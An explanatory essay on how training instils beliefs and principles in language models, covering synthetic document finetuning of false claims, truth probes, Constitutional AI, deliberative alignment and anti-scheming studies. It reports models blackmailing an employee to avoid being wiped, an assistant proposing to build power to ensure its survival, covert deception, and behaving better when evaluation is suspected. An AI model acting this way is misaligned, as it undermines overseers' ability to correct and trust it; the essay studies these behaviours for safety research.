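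The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because Qwen had begun to repeat itself. That is very little for a current reasoning model, so the result may not hold for models that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training has so far given models no incentive to question their deeply held beliefs, and that future training might. But they found no sign that larger models resist SDF better. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones, and among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the largest believed them most strongly.

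These results are discouraging for a factual principle. Suppose a model has absorbed the almanac's claim about the lighthouse together with plenty of supporting detail. Telling it to think hard about whether the claim is true is unlikely to help, because it will reason from the same details. It would need a premise about where those details came from.

### Looking for belief in the activations

What a model writes under questioning may not reveal how it represents a claim internally. Researchers therefore use truth probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations h after it has read a statement and calculate

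P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on statements of known truth sets w and b. Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 questions of general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements such as "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F". After SDF, it usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, except for the most egregious claims.

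Prompting had the same effect on the probe, even though a prompt does not change a model's weights and the prompted models often dropped their claims when challenged. The probe therefore seems to detect how a model is treating a statement at that moment, which may differ from how it would treat the statement without the prompt.

The classifier in the table is a probe from a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe still identified most of the false claims, and it could not have done this by merely detecting which claims SDF had added, because some of the true claims also came from synthetic documents.

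This does not prove that the model disbelieved them. Slocum and colleagues analyzed the probe and found that it responded partly to whether a statement seemed ordinary, and the synthetic documents contain far more words expressing surprise than normal web text. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' excited tone. That tone also made the claims easier to detect in conversation, as the trained models often named the implanted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. Other parts of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is harder to dismiss as evidence of disbelief, because a model might treat an implanted claim as a supposition.

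*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that after using SDF, researchers must still find out whether the model believes the claim, since it could be playing a role or believe the claim only in some contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* goes further. It doubts that language models have crisp beliefs and describes them as having a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies". On this view, the model that used the inverse cube law in calculations and rejected it in criticism had two tendencies rather than a hidden real opinion, and there may be no further fact about which tendency was the belief.

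The tests are useful either way, because a developer who wants a model to follow a principle needs to know in which situations it will.

### Knowing a claim without acting on it

SDF models do not always use what they learned as readily as the Fibonacci example suggests. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe this as one of their biggest difficulties. Their models could recall an implanted fact when asked, but the fact often had no effect on how the models reasoned or acted in a task.

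One of their examples resembles a stated principle. Documents saying that EU regulators prefer defensive programming, a style of coding that guards against errors, may not affect how a model refactors a TypeScript program. It can help to write documents saying that EU compliance requires a particular way of catching errors when refactoring TypeScript. The developer has then worked out the consequence, so the model only has to recall it. The most effective method was to put the actual test prompts in front of the training documents, although this damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation.

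The two studies are hard to compare, partly because Apollo's researchers mainly used different models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They also wanted the models to think of the fact without any cue, so they stopped using the marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each document, and in some experiments left out the web pages. The marker and web pages keep a model from bringing up an implanted claim where it is irrelevant, but they may also keep the model from thinking of the claim where it matters.

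Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, and they list the lack of normative ones as a limitation. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to testing normative beliefs, using synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on these documents changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour in downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect a downstream task, a test of gender bias. However, the effect on the model's answers weakened as questions moved further from politics.

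In *Shallow Beliefs*, a model professed that cheating in training was compatible with good behaviour, yet it misbehaved more widely after learning to cheat. The study used about 56,000 documents with 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as a standard run by Slocum and colleagues, so a shortage of documents is unlikely to explain the failure.

Documents may be better suited to teaching factual claims than views. A report that condemns factory farming gives a model evidence about farms and about what people think of them, and the model can learn to predict such reports accurately without becoming more inclined to act against factory farming. In a conversation that expresses a view, the model is trained to state the view as its own. This would explain why the documents and the conversations had different results, but the two experiments also covered different topics, so the explanation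 remains a guess. SDF on constitutions is meant to avoid this problem by using documents about the model's own character.

### Believing whatever the prompt contains

SDF needs a new training run for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, researchers tried to replace these runs with a single one by training models to treat anything inside a special tag as true. They generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields, from astronomy to video games, and had a model write documents that took each claim for granted. During training, every document followed a tag containing its claim.

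The researchers counted an answer as belief only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning before it cited the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on simple questions about unseen claims was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 claims, and each further tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the test easier. For false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000.

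Despite the low starting point, the original model did not ignore the tag. When it followed a claim, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. Much of what the model learned in training was therefore to stop saying so. This is a loss for anyone who wants to correct the model later, because a phrase like "according to the prompt" records where a claim came from, which would let the model discount a bad source.

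A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept this habit. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it followed the tag about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. The researchers conclude that it was mostly following the tag rather than believing it. Claims about events after the end of the training data also worked badly, although they were among the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF. A model that knows nothing about an event has no reason to think it learned about the event anywhere but in the prompt.

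Under pressure, the Qwen3-8B model trained on the tag held to implanted claims less firmly than models that had undergone SDF on a single claim. It gave way more often when a user objected twice, and it was less likely to keep to the claim when a question presupposed the truth. For example, when the tag had placed New York in the Himalayas, a question might ask about ferry routes along the city's Atlantic coast. But the model kept most of its ability to distinguish real people and places from fictional ones, whereas ordinary SDF made models worse at this. Deeply implanting a single falsehood can evidently disturb a model's judgement about unrelated things.

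The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that followed the claim without mentioning the tag. The measured rate of belief rose, and on some tests it nearly matched the rate from ordinary SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the rise is weaker evidence of belief.

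The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a model that believes a claim leaves out the source in 90% of its answers, and a model that is only obeying the prompt does so in 20%. An answer without a source then multiplies the odds that the model believes the claim by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If training teaches the obedient model to leave out the source 90% of the time too, the factor falls to 1. Its answers then look more like those of a model that believes the claim, but a missing source is no longer evidence of belief.

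The researchers measured how strongly a model's activity marks a statement as false, a check they had not trained against. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would tend to produce at the end, and looked at how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. A model that had undergone SDF on one claim showed little sign of these words for that claim, but still showed them for other false claims. For claims in the tag, the signs stayed weak even after reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that the model was quietly rejecting the claims, but it could still have learned to follow the tag without judging them at all.

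### Rewritten or suppressed

Training a model to output that cakes bake at 450°F may erase its old knowledge that they bake at 350°F, or may leave that knowledge intact but unused. The difference matters when training is meant to correct a model, because suppressed knowledge can return in situations the training did not cover.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar that let them distinguish a model's use of a rule from its understanding of it. Each symbol in the grammar expands into a pair of lower symbols, which expand in turn, down to the tokens of the text. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers trained a small network on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six.

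The network soon stopped producing the other three expansions. But when one of them appeared in its input, the network still treated it as equivalent to the permitted ones and used it to predict what came next. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Rules also took longer to suppress the higher they were in the grammar, by a factor of about √3 per level in this experiment.

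Luo and colleagues trace the two speeds to different kinds of movement in the weights. With the training algorithm they used, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the training data keep pushing the weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they mostly cancel out and the distance grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

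steady push: t ≈ d / η

random drift: t ≈ (d / η)²

Dividing the learning rate by 10 should make a steady change take 10 times as many steps and a random one 100 times as many. When the researchers varied the learning rate, suppression of the old expansions scaled like a steady change, and loss of understanding scaled like a random one. They then changed the training to stop pushing against expansions that were already rare. The network's understanding decayed just as before, so the loss was a side effect of continued training.

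A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped producing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. They found the same delay between the two changes in larger models that write code, but only in limited cases.

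These experiments narrowed the model's training data without contradicting it, whereas SDF trains the model on claims that contradict what it learned earlier. Still, several of the results on implanted claims are consistent with suppression. The model trained to believe in an inverse cube law could still recognise it as false, and Qwen could still identify 350°F as common advice. Slocum and colleagues also found that SDF works with the smallest possible LoRA update, of rank one, if training makes ten passes through the documents. Such a small change seems more likely to redirect the network than to replace everything it had learned about baking. After SDF, the truth probe classified the 350°F claim as false, but this is only weak evidence against suppression because a prompt produced the same result.

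### When the common pattern wins

A model can also lose a rule it has learned while the evidence for that rule is still in its training data. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a network with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it used "she" for girls' names, with openings such as "Sue cried because". By step 925, it preferred "she" to "he" in 94% of these cases. By step 3,500, it almost never did, although it still correctly chose "he" after boys' names.

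The researchers tracked the average difference

log P("she") − log P("he")

after girls' names. It fell below zero within 100 steps of the collapse in both runs where they could measure it reliably. The network had not forgotten how to continue such sentences. The general habit of writing "he", which is more common in the web text, had overtaken the rule. When they trained the same network on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which girls' names and "she" often appear together, the rule survived in all nine runs.

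Li and Sreedhar tested whether the frequency of examples was responsible by changing the data. In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of the correct uses of "an" before vowels in TinyStories with "a". The second column below is converted from the ratios they report.

| Share of "an" replaced | Remaining examples that follow the rule | Test cases where the network follows it |
|---|---|---|
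| 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 50% | 48% | 67% |
| 67% | 32% | 49% |
| 75% | 24% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network's adherence to the rule fell roughly in line with the share of examples that obeyed it, though it stayed somewhat above that share when the examples were mixed. The network behaved as if it were counting examples, whereas someone who understood the rule might have treated the exceptions as mistakes, at least while they were in the minority.

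Restoring the pronoun rule was much harder than destroying it. Li and Sreedhar added examples of the rule to the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, but no run produced a recovery that passed their controls. In the collapsed networks, a classifier given the activations just before the pronoun could hardly predict whether the name had been a girl's. So more than the output had changed, unlike in the early stages of Luo and colleagues' experiments.

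Scale seems to protect against this particular collapse. In the public Pythia models, the pronoun rule also emerged and then declined in the smallest versions, but it did not collapse in those with 410 million weights or more. A large model is therefore unlikely to forget which pronoun goes with Sue. It is less clear whether it would keep a rarer rule, such as a principle that appears in a few thousand documents and has many counterexamples in the pretraining corpus.

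The bilingual experiment suggests a way to test whether the old knowledge survives SDF. Researchers could train the model that believes 450°F is correct on ordinary recipes and count how many it takes to restore 350°F. If a few dozen are enough, after thousands of documents were needed to implant the falsehood, the old knowledge was probably still there. Its survival would be desirable for a normative principle such as "do not deceive", because the model should still understand deception. But if a claim from the discredited almanac survived in this way, the correction could fail as soon as later training or an unfamiliar question favoured the old answer.

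## Using a written constitution to produce and grade training examples

Models generally apply a principle far better when it is in their prompt than when they have only met it in training. Developers can exploit this difference. They put a principle such as "do not deceive" in a prompt, have a model apply it to particular answers, and train on the answers that result. The principles usually come from a constitution, a document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. (OpenAI calls its own a model spec.)

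### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version of this method, developed at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that this network scores highly. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai and colleagues kept the human judgements about helpfulness but replaced those about harm with judgements from a model guided by 16 short principles.

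The first stage produces training examples, starting with a model that has learned only to be helpful and will assist with almost anything. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add an instruction, drawn at random from the constitution, to identify how this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers then instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model strongly advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.

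The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original requests paired with the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. The training examples left out the harmful draft, the critique and the principle, so the wifi example contained only the request and a refusal that gives reasons.

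The second stage grades answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them under another randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. A third network, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

σ( r(A) − r(B) ) ≈ P(A)

where P(A) is the feedback model's probability that A is the better answer, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the feedback model favours A with 80% probability, the two scores should differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. The preference model never sees the principles either.

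When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Keeping these probabilities between 40% and 60% gave better results. This limits the difference in scores to ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

In conversations with the largest models, with 52 billion weights, crowdworkers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the older assistant often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". This was an important result in 2022 because it showed that a short list of principles and a model's own judgement could replace a lot of human labelling. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless, while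 the human judgements used to train the older assistant had rewarded evasiveness.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a related method for models that reason in writing before they answer. Melody Guan and colleagues put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, let a model reason about a request and answer it, and then deleted the system prompt from the example. A reward model with access to the rules filtered the examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on those that remained. They then used reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve the fine-tuned model's reasoning.

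In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution code, how to take untraceable payments for a porn site. The trained model, o1, decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", recalls a rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses.

This is a form of distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher's advantage is that it has the rules in its prompt. If x is a request, s the text of the rules, z the written reasoning and y the answer, fine-tuning maximises

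Σ log P_student(z, y | x), where z and y come from P_teacher(z, y | s, x)

Only the teacher has the rules in its prompt. Without the filter, the ideal student would still respond to every request as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher declines a certain kind of request 95% of the time with the rules in its prompt and 40% of the time without them. Training pushes the student towards declining 95% of the time, or more often if the filter discards the teacher's mistakes.

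Deleting the rules is essential because a student that could see them would already predict the teacher's answers well and have little to learn. This may have happened with the instruction to pretend in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Deleting the rules also helps in practice, because including every policy in the prompt makes responses slow and a model may still miss the instruction that matters, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

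The first stage of Constitutional AI fits the same formula if we leave out z, because its training examples contain the revised answer but not the critique. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way loses the knowledge of the rules themselves. This is slightly unfair, since the revised answer about the wifi does give a reason. But deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that refers to the rules, so the model can learn to write out a rule from memory and then reason from it in context. Each example also goes from a request to the relevant rule, as the model must when it uses the rule.

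Other developers have adopted the method. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version in which researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a policy for each of eight risk categories as it generated examples. Anthropic has used a similar procedure as a baseline for comparison with training on documents about a constitution.

Distillation alone doesn't teach the student to apply a principle better than the teacher does with that principle in context. A capable teacher may apply "do not deceive" well. But a teacher that can't identify which of its beliefs came from the almanac will apply "the almanac is unreliable" badly, and the student will learn to do the same.

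### What else would fit the verdicts

In both methods, a model applies the principle in context, and the final model is trained on the resulting verdicts, with or without the reasoning behind them. Many rules fit the same verdicts. A model could learn to refuse the wifi request because answering would help someone do harm, or because the request contains the word "hack". These two rules give different answers when a homeowner asks how to keep hackers out, or when a harmful request doesn't contain that word.

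*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this gap is fundamental. A constitution is normative, but training on critiqued and revised examples is descriptive, and matching a pattern in those examples is not the same as grasping a principle. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle what any particular model has learned. People also learn honesty largely from examples and corrections, and we judge whether they have understood it by how they act in situations nobody prepared them for.

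Some of Bai and colleagues' findings support the rival explanation. The number of principles in the constitution did not significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions still improved. For large models, skipping the critique made little difference. The principles may mainly have cued a general sense of harmlessness that the model already had, much as models in *Verdict Without the Rule* often reached the right verdict after researchers had deleted the regulation.

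Training for too long made the pattern easier to see, because the assistant began adding stock reassurance to its answers to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no, explained why, and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This reassurance presumably scored well with the preference model, but it is hard to see how it applies the constitution.

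None of this shows how closely a model follows any one principle in its constitution. More than two years after the method appeared, nobody had investigated this, according to *C3AI* (2025).

### One general principle

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner test of what a principle's wording contributes. The researchers started with five traits that might be dangerous in an AI system: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a tendency to take risks. They generated questions about these traits, with pairs of answers. A feedback model judged the pairs twice, once under principles that named the traits and once under principles that referred only to what was best for humanity. The researchers trained a preference model on each set of judgments. Because the questions and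 answers were identical, any difference between the two preference models had to come from the principles.

The general principle did almost as well as the specific ones on some of the traits. It did worst on the desire for an identity, where its preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection with the good of humanity. But several of the nine wordings of the general principle contrast humanity's good with the AI's own interests, so they did partly address power and self-preservation.

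The results on ordinary harm are more surprising. The researchers tested the preference models on 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful, and the general principle produced better judgements than the specific ones. A third preference model, trained under the general principle with a wider range of questions about AI traits, even outperformed one trained on human judgements of harm. None of its training data targeted ordinary harm, so memorised verdicts about power-seeking cannot explain this result.

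This resembles the experiments in *Connecting the Dots*, where models inferred an unstated rule from many examples. The preference model was trained only on verdicts, and what it learned extended to a new subject. Size mattered here too, since the general principle seemed to work on the AI traits only in the largest preference model, with 175 billion weights, although smaller ones could detect ordinary harm fairly well. A large model probably has a concept that connects seizing power with other ways of harming people, and the verdicts may have taught it to use that concept.

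Generalisation in the opposite direction was much weaker. Kundu and colleagues also trained an assistant with the original constitution, which concerns ordinary harm. When asked what it would do if others wanted to take something essential to its survival, this assistant suggested hiding the thing and "Building up my own power" to deter them. The assistant trained for the good of humanity replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival. But the two assistants' preference models had learned from different questions as well as different principles, so we can't attribute the contrast to the principles alone.

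The assistants trained with the general principle also expressed almost no preferences about anything. Asked whether they would say that we should welcome immigrants, they replied that an AI system should not express opinions on such matters. None of the nine wordings requires this neutrality. But in the training questions, the better answer was usually the one in which the AI disclaimed any desires of its own, and the rule "express no preferences" fits those verdicts very well. The assistants therefore seem to have learned a general rule rather than a list of verdicts, but not the rule stated in the principle.

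### Deception in unfamiliar tasks

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with a principle very close to "do not deceive". Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to teach two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, a short set of rules. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and follow the rules in unfamiliar situations.

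The researchers then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They used more than 180 test environments in 26 groups, which other researchers had built separately with different methods so that they would not resemble the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The models quoted the rules in their reasoning on the new tasks, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to this.

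This is considerably better evidence of a learned principle than refusals of requests like those in training. It is still unclear how much the new rules contributed. The project started from models already in use in ChatGPT, which had been through a lot of alignment training, according to a talk by one of the researchers, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, so the rules may have strengthened an existing aversion to deception. The quotations also don't prove that a rule determined what the model did. In the study by Tan and colleagues, Llama's responses named one kind of reasoning but used another.

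Alternatively, the models may have learned to behave well when they suspect a test. Training made them more likely to recognise that researchers were evaluating them. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) also warns that this awareness complicates the results. A model that is honest only when it thinks someone is checking would get almost the same verdicts in training as one that is always honest, but it would have missed the point of the rule about unfamiliar situations.

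On conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the training cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a factor of about 2, compared with about 30 in the other tests. OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable and does not fully understand the difference. But if the difference arises partly because the models recognized they were being tested, the smaller improvement is the better guide to how they would behave in ordinary use.

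### Training on changing constitutions

Changing the principles from one training example to the next makes it harder for a model to succeed by learning fixed verdicts. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each training prompt a constitution of principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. The model had to write a draft, check it against this constitution, and revise it if necessary. It first learned this format through fine-tuning on critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the draft. It also penalised drafts worse than the original model's answer, to stop the model from writing bad drafts that are easy to improve.

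Unlike in the earlier methods, the constitution stays in the prompt when people use the model. The training is meant to teach the model to apply principles, so the right test is whether it can apply new ones. Bell and colleagues tested this with 16 principles kept out of training and with professional standards from finance and medicine. Across five models, a judge preferred the trained model's answers on the new principles to those of the original model with the same constitution in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons.

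One of the models, Olmo-3-7B, also has a version made with Constitutional AI. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model trained on changing constitutions.

| Principles tested | Against Constitutional AI, new principles in its prompt | Against Constitutional AI, no principles in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New general principles | 77.1% | 76.8% |
| Finance | 59.0% | 78.8% |
| Medicine | 72.4% | 76.9% |

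The second column is hardly a fair comparison, because a model can't follow standards it hasn't seen. Comparing the columns is more informative. Adding the new general principles to the Constitutional AI model's prompt did not help it at all against this opponent, as we would expect if its weights encoded a fixed idea of a good answer. But adding the financial standards helped it a great deal, so it could still use principles in its prompt.

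Part of the new method's advantage comes from revising more often. Bell and colleagues compared it with prompting the untrained model to critique and revise its answer. Among cases where both methods revised, the new method won 55% of comparisons with Olmo-3-7B, which is not clearly better than chance, but it still won at least 64% with three of the other models. The judge may also have favored the new method slightly too much. It preferred the new method's answers in 91.3% of a sample of comparisons, while the majority of human annotators preferred them in 85.3%.

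The trained model may be following whatever principles it receives, or it may have become better at writing answers that most people would approve of. Typical principles ask for friendly or accessible answers, and a generally good answer will satisfy many of these. The safety tests help to distinguish the two possibilities because they included constitutions that call for bad behaviour. With a constitution meant to induce social bias, the untrained model had a bias score of 0.302 on ambiguous questions and the trained model scored −0.006, where 0 means no bias. Training had therefore made the model worse at following this constitution. This is good for safety and may reflect sound judgement about which principles deserve to be followed, but a model that had learned only to apply the principles it is given would not behave this way.

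### How the judge reads the principle

Every method here relies on a model to decide what a principle means in each case. That model learned the meaning of "harmful" and "good for humanity" from its training text. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem for their general principle, because the interpretation will depend on culture and probably vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model will tend to favour the majority view in its training data, and that users may find this bias hard to detect before the model is in use.

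Different models interpret the same principles differently. *CAPE* (2025) reports that models' critiques based on natural-language principles agreed 67% of the time. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's published spec and agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted its principles in fundamentally different ways. The same study found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to all violate the spec in scenarios where they disagreed strongly, and that some of these scenarios put the spec's principles in direct conflict.

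When principles conflict, a judge may have to supply a priority that the constitution leaves out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. Answer A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Answer B is shorter and recommends one. Each meets a different two of the four criteria, so the criteria can't decide between them without weights. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its criteria have a weight of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, and B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped.

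Pan and colleagues tested whether judges recognise such cases. They told six open models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The models had to declare the comparison undecided unless one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion, and they were not allowed to choose the answer that won on most criteria. In 1,345 conflicts where neither answer met that standard, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model's choice stayed the same after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had picked the answer that won on most criteria. When allowed to reason, the models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But models can't work out a priority by reasoning if nobody has stated one. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under criteria with no stated priorities, it picked a winner without declaring the assumption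 behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls a similar effect "normative smuggling", in which the judge's own values enter a verdict that appears to follow from the rubric. If the verdict becomes a training label, the next model learns those values along with the principle, and the label does not distinguish between them. Bai and colleagues drew from 16 principles partly because the variety made their preference model more robust. That reduces the influence of any one wording, but the same model interprets all 16.

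Two judges who follow the same rule exactly can still reach different verdicts if they assess the answers differently. Pan and colleagues used human raters' scores on individual criteria to calculate which answer each rater should prefer under a fixed rule. Where the rule gave a clear winner, it disagreed with the rater's actual preference in only 0.6% of cases. When they applied the same rule to the average of other people's scores for those answers, disagreement rose to 28.8%. A model that judges on someone's behalf is in the same position as those other people, because it relies on its own assessment of the answers.

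A model can still improve by training on its own judgements. In one experiment, Bell and colleagues used the untrained version of Tulu-3-8B as the judge for its own reinforcement learning. This raised its win rate over the original model from 78.2% after fine-tuning alone to 89.2%, compared with 94.7% when a stronger model was the judge. They suggest that models are better at recognising an answer that conforms to a principle than at writing one at the first attempt. If so, these methods use one part of a model's stored knowledge to correct another. For example, a model that has learned to exaggerate from sales letters, but can also recognise exaggeration, can learn to exaggerate less.

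The same process can't correct a mistake that the judge shares. If the judge doesn't treat a truncated axis on a sales chart as deceptive, it won't penalize such charts under "do not deceive", however many examples it grades. More specific principles help when the developer can foresee the mistake, and Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. Rules that a computer can check depend least on the judge's opinions. *CAPE* reports 99.7% agreement for such rules, but they cover properties such as the structure of an answer and can seldom determine whether a chart misleads its readers.

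## Training on the text of the principles and the reasons for them

Because many rules can fit the same graded answers, developers have begun to train models on the constitution itself. They use documents that describe it, stories about AI systems that act on it, and answers that explain why one action is better than another.

Training on the principles and the reasons for them is also meant to change what models learn about AI in pretraining. The internet contains a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which a machine turns against the people who built it. A model trained on such stories may predict that an AI under threat will behave badly, and may then behave that way itself when a prompt puts it in that position.

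### What a model expects of AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* compares four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations for one version and badly for the other. Before any training as an assistant, each version had to choose between two actions, such as designing its successor to follow the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

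| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misconduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers generated the documents from the questions in the first column, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. No document matched the questions in the second column, so the effect of the good examples spread to new situations. It may not have spread far, since those questions also concerned AI risk and offered the same kind of choice. The documents about misconduct made no difference on the second-column questions.

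All four versions then went through the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the version trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the version trained on text about misconduct now did better than the ordinary one.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to change such expectations in its own models. In one test, an AI agent that handles an organisation's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues came to think it more likely that safety training had not covered this kind of situation than that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely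 of chats, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

A variation on one test supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The safety training had evidently attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, and had changed the model's expectations of other AI systems less.

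To change those expectations, the researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, and then on ordinary chats. This significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories were not written to be about blackmail. But the model could have improved without reinterpreting the science fiction from its earlier training. It may have averaged the old stories with the new ones, as a network shifts its choice of pronoun when the balance of examples changes.

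### Refusals with and without reasons

The most direct remedy is to train the model on situations like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 answers, or 30 million tokens, in which Claude faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these answers reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

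They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to be "deeply committed to honesty", and deleted the instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The model behaved well in these answers too, but it spent more time on the ethics of what it was doing. Training on the answers generated with the best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%.

Both sets of answers reach the same verdict, so a model that learned only verdicts should have gained about as much from either. The difference in gains is therefore good evidence that the explanation matters. The explanations weren't the only difference, though, because the best instruction also asked the model to admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The plain refusals also gave some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model writes that sabotage would compromise its integrity,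 but most of the answer concerns the practical situation.

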